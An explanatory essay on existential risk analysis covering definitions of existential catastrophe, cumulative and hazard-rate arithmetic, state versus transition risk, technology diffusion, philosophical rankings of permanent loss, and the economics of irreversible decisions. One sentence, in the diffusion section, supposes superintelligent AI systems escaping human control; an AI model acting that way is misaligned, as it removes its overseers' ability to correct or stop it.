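# Irreversibility and Cumulative Risk from Spreading Technologies in Existential Risk Analysis

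## What permanence, exposure and spread mean in existential risk analysis

Existential risk analysis is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently destroy most of its prospects. Researchers compare threats such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and try to work out which deserve the most effort. The term dates from 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, divided global dangers into "endurable" ones, which humanity can recover from or find ways to cope with, and "terminal" ones, which destroy humanity or cripple it for good. He reserved the word "existential" for terminal risks.

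"Endurable" is a cold word for some of Bostrom's own examples, which include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade. A later essay, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012; printed in *Global Policy* in 2013), plots world population over the last century and points out that the 1918 influenza pandemic and both world wars scarcely register on the graph. These were horrors, but the world recovered from them, at least in population.

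A rare disaster can be more dangerous than a frequent one if it is more likely to cause a permanent loss. As a hypothetical example, suppose a frequent disaster strikes once a century on average, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each time that humanity never recovers. A rare disaster strikes once in ten thousand years on average, but humanity never recovers in half of all cases. The frequent disaster happens a hundred times as often, but its yearly chance of causing a permanent loss is 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 20,000 for the rare one. By this measure, the rare disaster is five times as dangerous.

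### Existential catastrophe, global catastrophe and the chance of no recovery

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future. An existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. The literature mostly uses two wordings. In his later essay, Bostrom describes a risk that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic ...". In *The Precipice*, a book for general readers, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

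Bostrom's version includes the word "premature" because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only when the universe runs down, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Bostrom wrote "Earth-originating intelligent life" instead of *Homo sapiens* because our descendants might evolve into another species without anything having gone wrong.

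Both wordings cover more than extinction. Ord describes the loss of potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures, and he names three: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. The general term for the last is lock-in, meaning a state of the world, such as a set of institutions or values, that becomes extremely hard to change. Greaves gives three examples. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer. Ord explicitly excludes a new dark age that eventually ends.

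Writers sometimes say "existential risk" when they mean an existential catastrophe. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, from the research organisation Convergence Analysis, cites a model by Millett and Snyder-Beattie in which each pandemic of a certain type has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". That figure must be the chance of an existential catastrophe, since almost any global pandemic carries some risk of extinction, however small.

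A global catastrophe is a disaster on a world scale from which recovery may still be possible. *Existential catastrophe*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, an online forum for the effective altruism movement, classes a collapse of civilisation as existential only if it is both global and irreversible. A global but reversible collapse is a global catastrophe. How large a disaster must be to count as global is less settled. Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković, whom Convergence Analysis quotes, refer loosely to serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and set no numerical threshold. Any estimate of the probability of "global catastrophe" therefore depends on the threshold its author chose.

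The link between the two kinds of catastrophe is the chance of no recovery: the probability that a global catastrophe, once it has happened, turns out to be permanent in its effect on humanity's potential. For a one-off disaster such as a war or a pandemic,

existential risk = probability of the disaster × chance of no recovery.

If the disaster kills everyone, the second factor is 1. For most other disasters, the second factor is much harder to estimate than the first, so two analysts who agree on the likelihood of a nuclear war can still differ a thousandfold on its existential risk.

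People living through a disaster also could not observe whether it was permanent. Greaves imagines an evaluator who speaks shortly after a totalitarian takeover of the world. The regime looks permanent, and it would be natural to call the takeover an existential catastrophe, but the evaluator cannot rule out that the regime will fall. She distinguishes definitions that depend on what actually happens from definitions that depend on what one could reasonably expect beforehand. The chance of no recovery is an expectation of the second kind. Ord's definition allows for some of this uncertainty, since he counts a collapse as existential even if "there remains some remote chance of recovery" (quoted by Convergence Analysis). He deliberately leaves the exact threshold vague.

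The multiplication works less well for losses that have no single disaster in them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) separates "decisive" risks, which arrive in one sudden event, from "accumulative" ones, in which damage builds up gradually until humanity cannot recover. For a gradual loss there is no clear first factor to multiply. Ord deals with slow processes such as climate change by dating the catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before the worst effects do. (Accumulative risk in this sense is a different thing from cumulative risk, which concerns probabilities added up over time.)

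### Hazard rate, period risk and cumulative risk

A probability of disaster means little without a stated length of time. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, usually a year, given that none has happened yet. Period risk is the probability of catastrophe within one stated period, such as a century. Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one catastrophe over a longer span, which may cover many such periods. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) ask whether faster technological progress could raise the hazard rate in the short run and still lower the risk that an existential catastrophe ever occurs.

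To get from the hazard rate to the cumulative risk, start with survival. If the risk in a given year is p, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. The chance of getting through two years is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. Whatever is left over is the chance that at least one catastrophe happens:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The condition "given that none has happened yet" justifies the multiplication, because it makes each year's p conditional on the world having survived every earlier year.

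When the risk changes from year to year, each year gets its own p, and one multiplies all the different survival chances together. The continuous version is neater. Slice the time into ever shorter intervals, add up the hazard rate over all of them (in calculus, integrate it), and call the total H. Then

cumulative risk = 1 − e^(−H),

where e is the constant 2.718…, the base of natural logarithms. Three cases over a century show how this behaves. They are illustrations and do not describe any actual threat.

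| Hazard rate | Simple sum over 100 years | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year, constant | 10% | about 9.5% |
| 1% a year, constant | 100% | about 63% |
| 0.1% a year at the start, doubling every 20 years | about 89% | about 59% |

In the 0.1% case, the simple sum is nearly right because two catastrophes are unlikely to fall in the same century. At 1% a year, the simple sum comes to 100%, which would mean certain disaster, but the correct calculation leaves a 37% chance of getting through the century. At any constant rate above zero, the cumulative risk approaches 100% over time, though more slowly at lower rates.

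The doubling case starts at the same 0.1% and ends the century at 3.2% a year. Over the first twenty years it is hard to tell from the constant case, with a cumulative risk of 2.8% rather than 2.0%. More than half of the century's summed hazard falls in the last twenty years. *Stable and Unstable Risks*, an online essay, calls risks "stable" if their yearly probability stays much the same, as with asteroid impacts, and "unstable" if it fluctuates. The short formula with a single p works only for stable risks.

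The same arithmetic can include the chance of no recovery. Suppose global catastrophe has a hazard rate of 1% a year and a 1 in 10 chance of no recovery, and each recovery returns the world to its earlier state. The hazard rate for existential catastrophe is then 0.1% a year. Over a century, there is a 63% chance of at least one global catastrophe and a 9.5% chance of a permanent one.

### State risk and transition risk

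The discussion so far has treated danger as something that builds up with exposure. This is true of state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Transition risks, or step risks, come from moving from one condition to another, however long the move takes. The distinction seems to come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the EA Forum wiki entry *State vs. step risk*.

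Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. If nobody builds a way to deflect them, an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Ord's estimate of about 1 in 1,000,000 per century for an existential catastrophe from an asteroid. At that rate, the cumulative risk would take a million years to reach 1%.

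The first use of an untested technology is an example of transition risk. Before the first atomic explosion in 1945, there was some concern that the blast might start a runaway reaction and "ignite" the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people could not be certain at the time and had to act on what they knew. The risk came from the detonation itself, so delaying the test for a year would not have increased it, and might have reduced the uncertainty if physicists had spent the year checking their calculations.

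Waiting raises a state risk because each further year in a dangerous condition multiplies the chance of survival by another factor of (1 − p), where p is the risk in that year. It need not raise a transition risk, because a transition contributes only one such factor, whenever it happens. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, describes this in terms of risky experiments and argues that faster progress leaves cumulative risk unchanged if it only brings the experiments forward. The paper makes an exception for cases where doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles the hazard rate, so that haste does raise the transition risk.

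The two kinds of risk often occur together, and delaying the transition then adds state risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the world faces a state risk of 0.1% a year and a transition with a 10% chance of catastrophe, which would remove the state risk if it went well. Waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of state risk, so it lowers the total risk only if the transition risk falls from 10% to below roughly 9.1% in that time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* frames the question of when to build superintelligent AI this way. It treats the arrival of such a system as the transition, and asteroids, nuclear war and similar threats as the state risks that build up in the meantime.

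One technology can bring both transition risk and state risk. Testing the first atomic bomb was a transition, while living with nuclear arsenals is a state in which the cumulative probability of all-out nuclear war grows with every year the arsenals exist.

### Diffusion, and three things that can be irreversible

Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more actors as cost, skill requirements and secrecy fall. It generally raises the hazard rate because more actors have more chances to cause a disaster, deliberately or by accident. Steady diffusion is one way a hazard rate could double every couple of decades, as in the third case above.

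Nuclear weapons have spread slowly. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because a bomb happens to need weapons-grade fissile material, which is rare and expensive to make. He compares technological discovery to drawing balls from an urn without knowing what is inside. A black ball would be a technology that is easy to make, does extremely widespread harm and allows no effective defence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* draws a similar contrast between nuclear weapons, which only a few actors have had, and synthetic biology, which might one day let anyone cause an existential catastrophe. In his talk *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen argues that the main danger of artificial superintelligence lies partly in diffusion, because such systems would make dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not the systems themselves escaped human control.

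People who call a technology "irreversible" may mean any of three things. A harm is irreversible when nobody can repair it, as with extinction. A discovery is irreversible because people cannot choose to forget that something is possible and how to do it. The release of a capability is irreversible when so many people have the means to use it that nobody can take those means back.

Discovery, release and harm do not always occur together, as an accident in pest-control research shows. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice instead produced a modified mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published the discovery in the open scientific literature, and Bostrom doubted that anyone could contain information from open research of this kind, however dangerous. Publication released only the information, and a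 reader would still have needed a laboratory and the skill to use it. The virus harmed no people because it does not infect humans, but the worry was that a similar change might make human smallpox deadlier.

The discovery of the atomic bomb was just as permanent, but scarce fissile material kept the capability from spreading with the knowledge. A discovery can therefore remain usable by only a few actors for decades. A capability can also spread widely without anyone having yet used it to do irreversible harm.

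Each kind of irreversibility therefore enters the calculation in a different place. An irreversible harm raises the chance of no recovery. An irreversible discovery or release affects the hazard rate, because it can create a new state risk that lasts as long as the knowledge or the means do. Vaccines, detection or control of materials can still lower that rate afterwards, but nobody can lower it by taking the discovery back.

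## Philosophical arguments for ranking permanent losses above recoverable ones

The special status of existential catastrophes rests on the claim that losing humanity's whole future is far worse than any disaster from which people recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued for this in *Reasons and Persons* by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and one that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he thought most people would believe the opposite.

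In a world of eight billion people, the 99% war kills about 7.9 billion. Killing the 80 million survivors as well adds only about 1% to the toll. Parfit's claim that this second loss is the greater one must therefore rest on something other than the people who die in the war.

The argument needs four premises. The first, which Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* makes explicit, is that the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people would eventually rebuild. The second is that humanity could then last a very long time, since the Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. The third is that life in that future would be worth having, and the fourth is that its absence would be a loss even though nobody would be there to suffer it.

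Whether survivors would rebuild is an empirical question. If the 99% war permanently ended civilisation, the two wars would be much closer in badness than Parfit supposed. *A New Typology of Risks* (Torres, 2015) extends the point to disasters that kill nobody. A repressive regime with permanent control of the world could prevent future lives worth living as effectively as extinction. The difference between peace and such a regime might then be as great as that between Parfit's two wars.

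### Bostrom's grid and the rule he drew from it

Bostrom built the contrast between recoverable and permanent loss into a grid. One side of the grid gives the scope of a risk, meaning how many people it affects, and the other gives its severity. His 2002 version had six boxes:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
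| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |

The version of Bostrom's grid that he published with Ćirković in 2008 added "imperceptible" harms and a "transgenerational" scope for harms that reach all later generations. Torres suspects that Bostrom made the change in scope because of how the earlier grid classified ageing. Ageing is global and terminal for each person, so it fell in the same box as extinction, although it does not end the human line. Bostrom's 2013 revision added another scope, "pan-generational".

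Torres objects that the categories of the 2008 grid overlap. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how far a harm spreads in space, whereas "transgenerational" describes both space and time. A mutation that begins in one person and passes to their descendants is both personal and transgenerational, but it can be placed in only one category. "Imperceptible" harms are also endurable. And because Bostrom and Ćirković counted a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life as "terminal", people could survive some terminal disasters. Torres would record spatial reach, duration and severity separately, and keep "terminal" for things that actually end.

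These are good reasons to redraw the grid, but they weaken the case for the ranking much less, since Torres still wants "existential risk" to cover both extinction and the worst disasters that people survive but never recover from.

Bostrom proposes a practical rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Because some risk of total destruction remains whatever anyone does, he argues, people following maximin would assume that the end is coming and enjoy the time they have left.

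Under maxipok, making an okay outcome better doesn't count. A golden age and a long, miserable muddle are both acceptable, provided neither is permanent ruin. Bostrom accepts that people have other moral aims and offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen partly defends its priorities in an online forum comment. He worries that attempts to improve values and institutions for the very long run are far more likely to lose their effect over time than attempts to prevent extinction, unless some event locks the improvement in.

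Bostrom also argues that ordinary risk management fails for existential risks. Societies learned to handle fires, epidemics and road accidents by suffering them and then changing their habits, but with an existential catastrophe "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". Someone has to foresee the danger and pay for precautions before any disaster has shown that they were necessary. As a last resort, Bostrom would even accept pre-emptive force against a country that refused to control a technology able to destroy the biosphere.

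Planners can still learn something from smaller disasters and near misses, and Bostrom himself expects measures against ordinary epidemics to reduce the danger from engineered ones. Acting early can also have a disadvantage, because waiting may bring useful information. Economists have formalised this trade-off.

### A collapse that lasts 10,000 years

Suppose a pandemic destroys civilisation everywhere. The survivors and their descendants live by subsistence farming for 10,000 years, then rebuild everything that was lost. Was the collapse an existential catastrophe?

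Under Ord's definition, a collapse from which humanity recovered was not an existential catastrophe in hindsight, because humanity's long-term potential survived. But Ord also counts a collapse as existential when only a remote chance of recovery remains. If the chance of recovery had looked like one in a hundred, survivors could have called the collapse existential under his definition, and the later recovery would have shown that they were wrong.

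Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, found the same problem in Bostrom's wording. They imagine a totalitarian regime that leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. This seems to count as an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to avoid it as any other. But if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent. They argue that the problem arises because potential is a matter of degree.

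Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. If the collapse cuts the chance of a flourishing future from near certainty to 1%, it immediately destroys about 99% of the expected value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. When recovery comes, most of that value returns. They call such a gain an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

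What if everyone expects the survivors' descendants to rebuild, provided they live long enough? The answer then depends on the other dangers they face. As a simple model, let each year of civilisation have the same value, let the collapse years have none, and let humanity run the same yearly risk of extinction, p, throughout. The collapse leaves only the futures in which humanity lasts the 10,000 years, so it destroys a share of expected value equal to 1 − (1 − p)^10,000. With invented values of p:

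| Yearly risk of extinction | Share of expected value lost |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% |

If the risk of extinction is one in a million, the collapse is a long interruption, but at one in a thousand, humanity would almost certainly die out before it could rebuild. A temporary collapse can therefore be an existential catastrophe on this definition if the risk is high enough.

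Greaves examines several alternatives. One replaces expected value with the value that humanity actually loses. If the rebuilt civilisation goes on to flourish for millions of years, the 10,000-year collapse does not count as an existential catastrophe, however hopeless it once looked. But helping someone across a road could change who is born later, and one of those people might set up a permanent dictatorship. Under this definition, the help would then count as an existential catastrophe, which Greaves finds a little strange, though perhaps not a serious problem.

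Another option is to define potential as the best future that remains possible. Greaves rejects this because almost nothing makes a good future strictly impossible. A regime with a 1% chance of being overthrown leaves the best possible future as good as before. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity. On this definition, the 10,000-year collapse would not count as a loss of potential even if the odds against recovery were a billion to one.

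She also considers defining potential as what humanity could expect to achieve if it followed the best possible course. This definition leaves out many of the cases that worry people most, in which humanity does not behave well. If the survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild but would probably spend 10,000 years fighting each other instead, their potential in this sense would hardly have fallen.

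Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity", judged on the available evidence. She suggests a threshold of 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. On her definition, a collapse that looks hopeless on the evidence is an existential catastrophe even if humanity later recovers. A collapse doesn't qualify if people confidently expect it to end.

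Greaves adds a refinement to separate causing a catastrophe from finding out about one. Suppose survivors discover, 500 years into a collapse, that they no longer have the minerals to rebuild. The discovery sharply lowers their expectations, but it did not cause the shortage, just as a bad medical test result reveals an illness without causing it. If one simply updates the probabilities on the news, a method known as conditioning, the discovery itself looks like an existential catastrophe. Greaves instead uses counterfactual imaging, which asks what would follow if the event happened, holding fixed whatever it does not cause.

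The expected-value definitions are the most useful for comparing risks in advance, because nobody yet knows which collapses will be temporary. But they require a probability of recovery, and the evidence for it may be poor.

### Permanence is only one part of the loss

Irreversibility alone does not make a loss existential. People hunted many large animals to extinction as they spread around the world, and a fire that destroys the only copy of a painting is just as final. Both are real losses, and some people would rank the loss of a species very highly, but humanity kept most of its prospects after both.

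A temporary catastrophe could also reduce expected value as much as extinction would, if it had enough victims. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in this century, all living in torment, after which the world returns to normal. She admits that the case is unrealistic and uses it to explain why one might make permanence a separate condition in the definition.

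*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) treats the total value of a state of affairs as its significance (average value per unit of time) multiplied by its persistence (how long it lasts). The absence of a lost painting is extremely persistent but has little significance for most people. A permanent world dictatorship would also be very persistent, and its significance would be large and negative.

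Their third factor, contingency, is how much of the value depends on a particular choice, compared with what would have happened otherwise. If a laboratory publishes a dangerous discovery that another would have made ten years later, the first laboratory is responsible for only ten extra years of that knowledge, even though the knowledge persists indefinitely. Those ten years could still matter a great deal if defences were not ready.

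Contingency also applies to preventing extinction. If humanity would have died out a century later anyway, preventing its extinction today gains one century rather than a billion years. David Thorstad's objection about repeated risk starts from this point.

### Objections and replies

Many people think it is good to make existing lives go well, but neither good nor bad to add new happy people to the world. On this view, Parfit's ranking reverses. The step from the 99% war to the 100% war kills another 80 million people, and the people who would have been born later lose nothing, because they never exist.

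The view that adding new lives is neutral faces a well-known difficulty. If adding a person with a good life leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same person with an even better life, then the two resulting worlds must be equally good. Yet the world with the better life is surely better. Defenders can answer that the resulting worlds are incomparable with the original rather than equal to it. Mogensen considers the arguments against neutrality "extremely strong", but philosophers still disagree.

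The dispute matters less for some catastrophes than for others. Extinction would kill everyone alive today, which is enough reason to spend a good deal on preventing it. Greaves points out that people who do not think extinction enormously bad may still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe, because it would make people's lives terrible. But people who hold this view lack Parfit's reason for ranking a small chance of extinction above a much larger chance of a war that leaves survivors.

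Other views give future people some weight, but only up to a limit. According to Beckstead's *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, the importance of preventing extinction depends partly on whether each further period of human flourishing adds less value than the one before. If the added value falls quickly, a billion more years might be worth little more than a thousand.

Parfit considered a limit on the value that happy lives can add within each period, so that a century with enough happy people gains nothing from having more. Extinction would still be a huge loss under this view, since each later century could add value up to its own limit. But he found a problem if the badness of suffering has no limit. An enormous population in which one life in every ten billion is not worth living would be bad overall if everyone lived in the same century, but very good if the same people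 were spread over many centuries. Parfit could not believe that timing alone made such a difference.

Discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the later they arrive, would reduce the value of the future even more. At 1% a year, an endless run of good years is worth only about as much as a hundred good years today. If the survivors of Parfit's 99% war took a thousand years to rebuild, each year of their new civilisation would count for about 1/20,000 of a year now, so most of the difference between that war and one that killed everyone would disappear.

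The usual reply distinguishes the reasons for discounting. Economists may discount future money because later generations will probably be richer, but this is no reason to value their lives less. They may also discount because the future might not happen, which is legitimate but already covered by the hazard rate. The only remaining reason is a preference for people simply because they live sooner. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) sees no good reason to prefer an unknown contemporary to an unknown successor. He cites guidelines from the UK's National Radiological Protection Board that require at least as much protection for future people as for those alive now.

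A different worry is that the future may not be good. Greaves describes views that put a very strong priority on reducing suffering. On these views, a future with a great deal of both happiness and misery might be worse than no future. Some writers think that humans do so much harm to other animals that early human extinction would be an improvement. Bostrom concedes that his argument assumes existence is not worse than non-existence. If it were worse, he writes, extinction would not be an existential disaster.

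Concern for animals need not lead to that conclusion. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a forum post, quotes Ord explaining that his focus on humanity does not exclude the value of animals or the environment. People might come to treat animals better, and human extinction would permanently remove that possibility. This reply depends on having some confidence that humanity would improve. If humanity instead spread animal suffering more widely, its survival would make things worse.

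The objection that tiny probabilities dominate the argument is harder to answer. Suppose that 10^17 people could live in the future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point would then be worth a billion lives in expectation. With numbers like these, almost any speculative project can have a higher expected value than a hospital that is certain to save a thousand people, and no one could ever check whether the project worked.

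Longtermism is the view that effects on the very distant future mainly determine what people ought to do. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines a related objection, that it is difficult to make a predictable difference so far ahead. In his models, which account for this difficulty, longtermism does well for people willing to act on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, but under some plausible assumptions the case for it depends heavily on such probabilities.

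Bostrom has a partial reply, which is that the danger is not tiny. In 2002 he wrote that it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. If he is right, governments can justify serious precautions without relying on astronomical numbers. The reply is weaker for an individual donor or a small project, because any one project may still change a large total risk by only a minute amount.

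The case against extinction also rests on reasons other than total happiness. Parfit mentioned the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, all of which would end with humanity. The philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams (1989), reviewing Parfit's book, preferred to base concern for the future on a commitment to humanity as a vast shared project. Kent thinks that lives have value largely because they form part of a continuing human history, so people alive now would lose something if they had no successors. For these reasons, even someone who rejects total utility can consider the end of humanity much worse than a recoverable disaster. However, the reasons are not quantitative, so they don't determine how much present welfare one should give up to reduce the risk.

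### How future lives change the acceptable risk from a collider

Kent wrote about two teams of physicists who assessed, in 1999 and 2000, whether the new heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into strange matter and eventually consume the Earth. The teams had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but they also calculated upper limits on its probability from the survival of the Moon and the observed rate of exploding stars.

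One team's main upper limit on the risk was 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, which it called "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied this by a world population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. The other team's most cautious figure, 1 in 100,000, gave 60,000. Kent doubted that anyone would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd", but Kent considered it elementary risk analysis. He stressed that the figures were upper limits, and all the evidence was compatible with a true risk of zero. He objected that the limits alone did not show the experiment to be safe.

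Kent derived a limit from British policy on nuclear waste. The policy required operators to keep working to reduce the risk of serious harm until it fell below one in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill about five people. The world's population was about a billion times larger than five, so consistency would require the risk of killing everyone to be a billion times smaller, or well below 10^−15 a year. This calculation gives no weight to future generations.

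Kent then included future lives, assuming a population of ten billion, lifespans of a hundred years and another billion years on Earth. This gives the 10^17 lives used above, which is ten million times the present population, so the acceptable risk falls by the same factor, to well below 10^−22 a year. He called the calculation crude, and it leaves out settlement of other planets, which could make the number of future lives far larger.

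Tightening the limit from 10^−15 to 10^−22 depends entirely on the value of people who do not yet exist. Someone who gives no weight to creating them would stop at 10^−15. Someone who discounts the future at 1% a year would stop at roughly the same point, because the billion years would then count for only about a hundred, or one more lifetime for each member of the population. Kent asked who would be harmed by the loss of future lives, and admitted that the possible answers raised difficulties. He suggested testing one's view by asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, which is Parfit's comparison again. Anyone who answers no, he wrote, will not find the stricter limit convincing.

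Critics could also say that Kent's risk limits ignore the benefits of research. Kent partly agreed, because a physics experiment has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves or enables many future lives, and this chance need not be small compared with 10^−15. Counting future generations therefore increases both the expected harm and the expected benefit. But he insisted that someone who takes a risk for the sake of its benefits cannot also call it negligible.

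Another objection is that such strict limits would halt much of human activity. Kent thought it was too early to assume this. He argued that more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments at Brookhaven could almost certainly have lowered the upper bounds on the risk substantially before the collider ran at full power.

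## Economic theory of irreversible choices under uncertainty

In the 1970s, economists worked out why delaying an irreversible decision can be worthwhile. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop an area of wilderness when the benefits of preserving it are uncertain. Because development can't be undone, preserving the land keeps the choice open. If decision-makers expect to learn more about the wilderness's value before they have to choose, an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits undervalues preservation. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict development to some extent.

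In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) reached a similar result by considering a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values make irreversible decisions too often. This is true even of risk-neutral planners, who value a gamble at its expected payoff.

### A worked example

Suppose a new technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case it causes a loss of 150 in the second period instead of the benefit.

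| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 | 4 |
| Release now, and withdraw if it proves harmful | 10 + 0.9 × 10 | 19 |
| Wait, learn the truth, and release only if it is harmless | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | Never release | 0 |

The last row is 0 because a late release without new information would be worth 9 − 15 = −6, so it is better not to release at all.

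A planner who ignores the possibility of learning values immediate release at 4 and waiting at 0, and so releases the technology. If the planner expects to learn the truth, waiting is worth 9 and becomes the better choice. The quasi-option value is the amount that the information adds to the value of waiting, which here is 9. Being able to withdraw the technology would add more, raising the value of immediate release by 15.

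By waiting, the planner gives up 10 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 15. If the chance of harm were below 1 in 15, the expected loss would be less than 10 and releasing at once would be better. If the chance were above 1 in 8, an irreversible release would have a negative expected value, and even a planner who ignored learning would reject it. Learning therefore changes the decision only when the chance of harm is between about 7% and 12.5%.

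For waiting to help, the information must also arrive without the release. If releasing the technology is the only way to learn the truth, waiting is worth 0 and release is the better choice, worth 4. But if the loss were 200 instead of 150, release would be worth −1, and the best choice would be never to release. Existential risks are the extreme case because, as Bostrom argued, people get no chance to learn from the error.

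Waiting is worth less when the information it provides is imperfect. Suppose a test passes every harmless technology but catches only half of the harmful ones. Waiting for it is worth 9 − 7.5 = 1.5, less than the 4 from immediate release. The test would have to catch at least two-thirds of harmful technologies to justify the delay. People must also be willing to act on the result. If a company will release the technology in the second period whatever the test shows, waiting is worth −6, worse than immediate release.

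### When precautions are irreversible too

The wilderness example has only one irreversible option, but precautions can also be hard to undo. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD gives the example of fishing fleets, where money spent on specialised equipment is difficult to recover. A government that expects better information may therefore have a reason to delay spending on protection.

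Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and money spent on a power plant that turns out to be unnecessary is hard to recover. The prospect of learning more may therefore justify either lower emissions today, to avoid lasting environmental damage, or less investment in pollution control, to avoid wasting money. Kolstad (1996) analysed these opposing effects in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*.

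Suppose equipment costing 6 would prevent a climate loss of 100, which otherwise has a 10% chance of happening. Buying it now is worth 10 − 6 = 4. If the government can first find out whether the loss is coming, and the equipment will still work, it has only a 10% chance of needing to spend the 6, so waiting is worth 0.1 × (100 − 6) = 9.4. But delay may make part of the loss unavoidable. If more than 54% of the loss becomes unavoidable, buying the equipment now is better.

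Choosing an emissions level also differs from choosing whether to build or preserve, because a government can pick any level and adjust it later, making deeper cuts if it gets bad news. The irreversibility of past emissions then matters only if the government would want to go beyond cuts and remove gas from the atmosphere.

Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* that the earlier result does not automatically apply to climate change. In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein had set out conditions under which expecting to learn guarantees more caution, and others under which it guarantees less. Even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither set. Times Higher Education reported the Ulphs' broader claim that cutting carbon dioxide emissions would be economically damaging and that increasing them might even be beneficial. Epstein's conditions cannot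 support that claim, because they concern only whether the prospect of learning should change the size of the cuts. A government can have good reasons to reduce emissions even if it does not expect to learn more.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the original result holds more widely than economists generally recognise, in particular whenever the value of information increases with flexibility. The result can fail when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. For example, someone who badly needs the technology's benefit this year may be unwilling to wait, even for a larger expected benefit next year.

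### Sunstein's precautionary rule

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has turned option value into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes it as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and preserve flexibility while new information comes in. In the worked example, the premium is the 10 lost in the first period.

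This is more demanding than the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, which only rules out using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers weak precautionary principles of this kind sensible. He objects to strong versions that tell regulators to avoid every possible harm, because regulating and not regulating can both cause harm, and both would therefore be forbidden.

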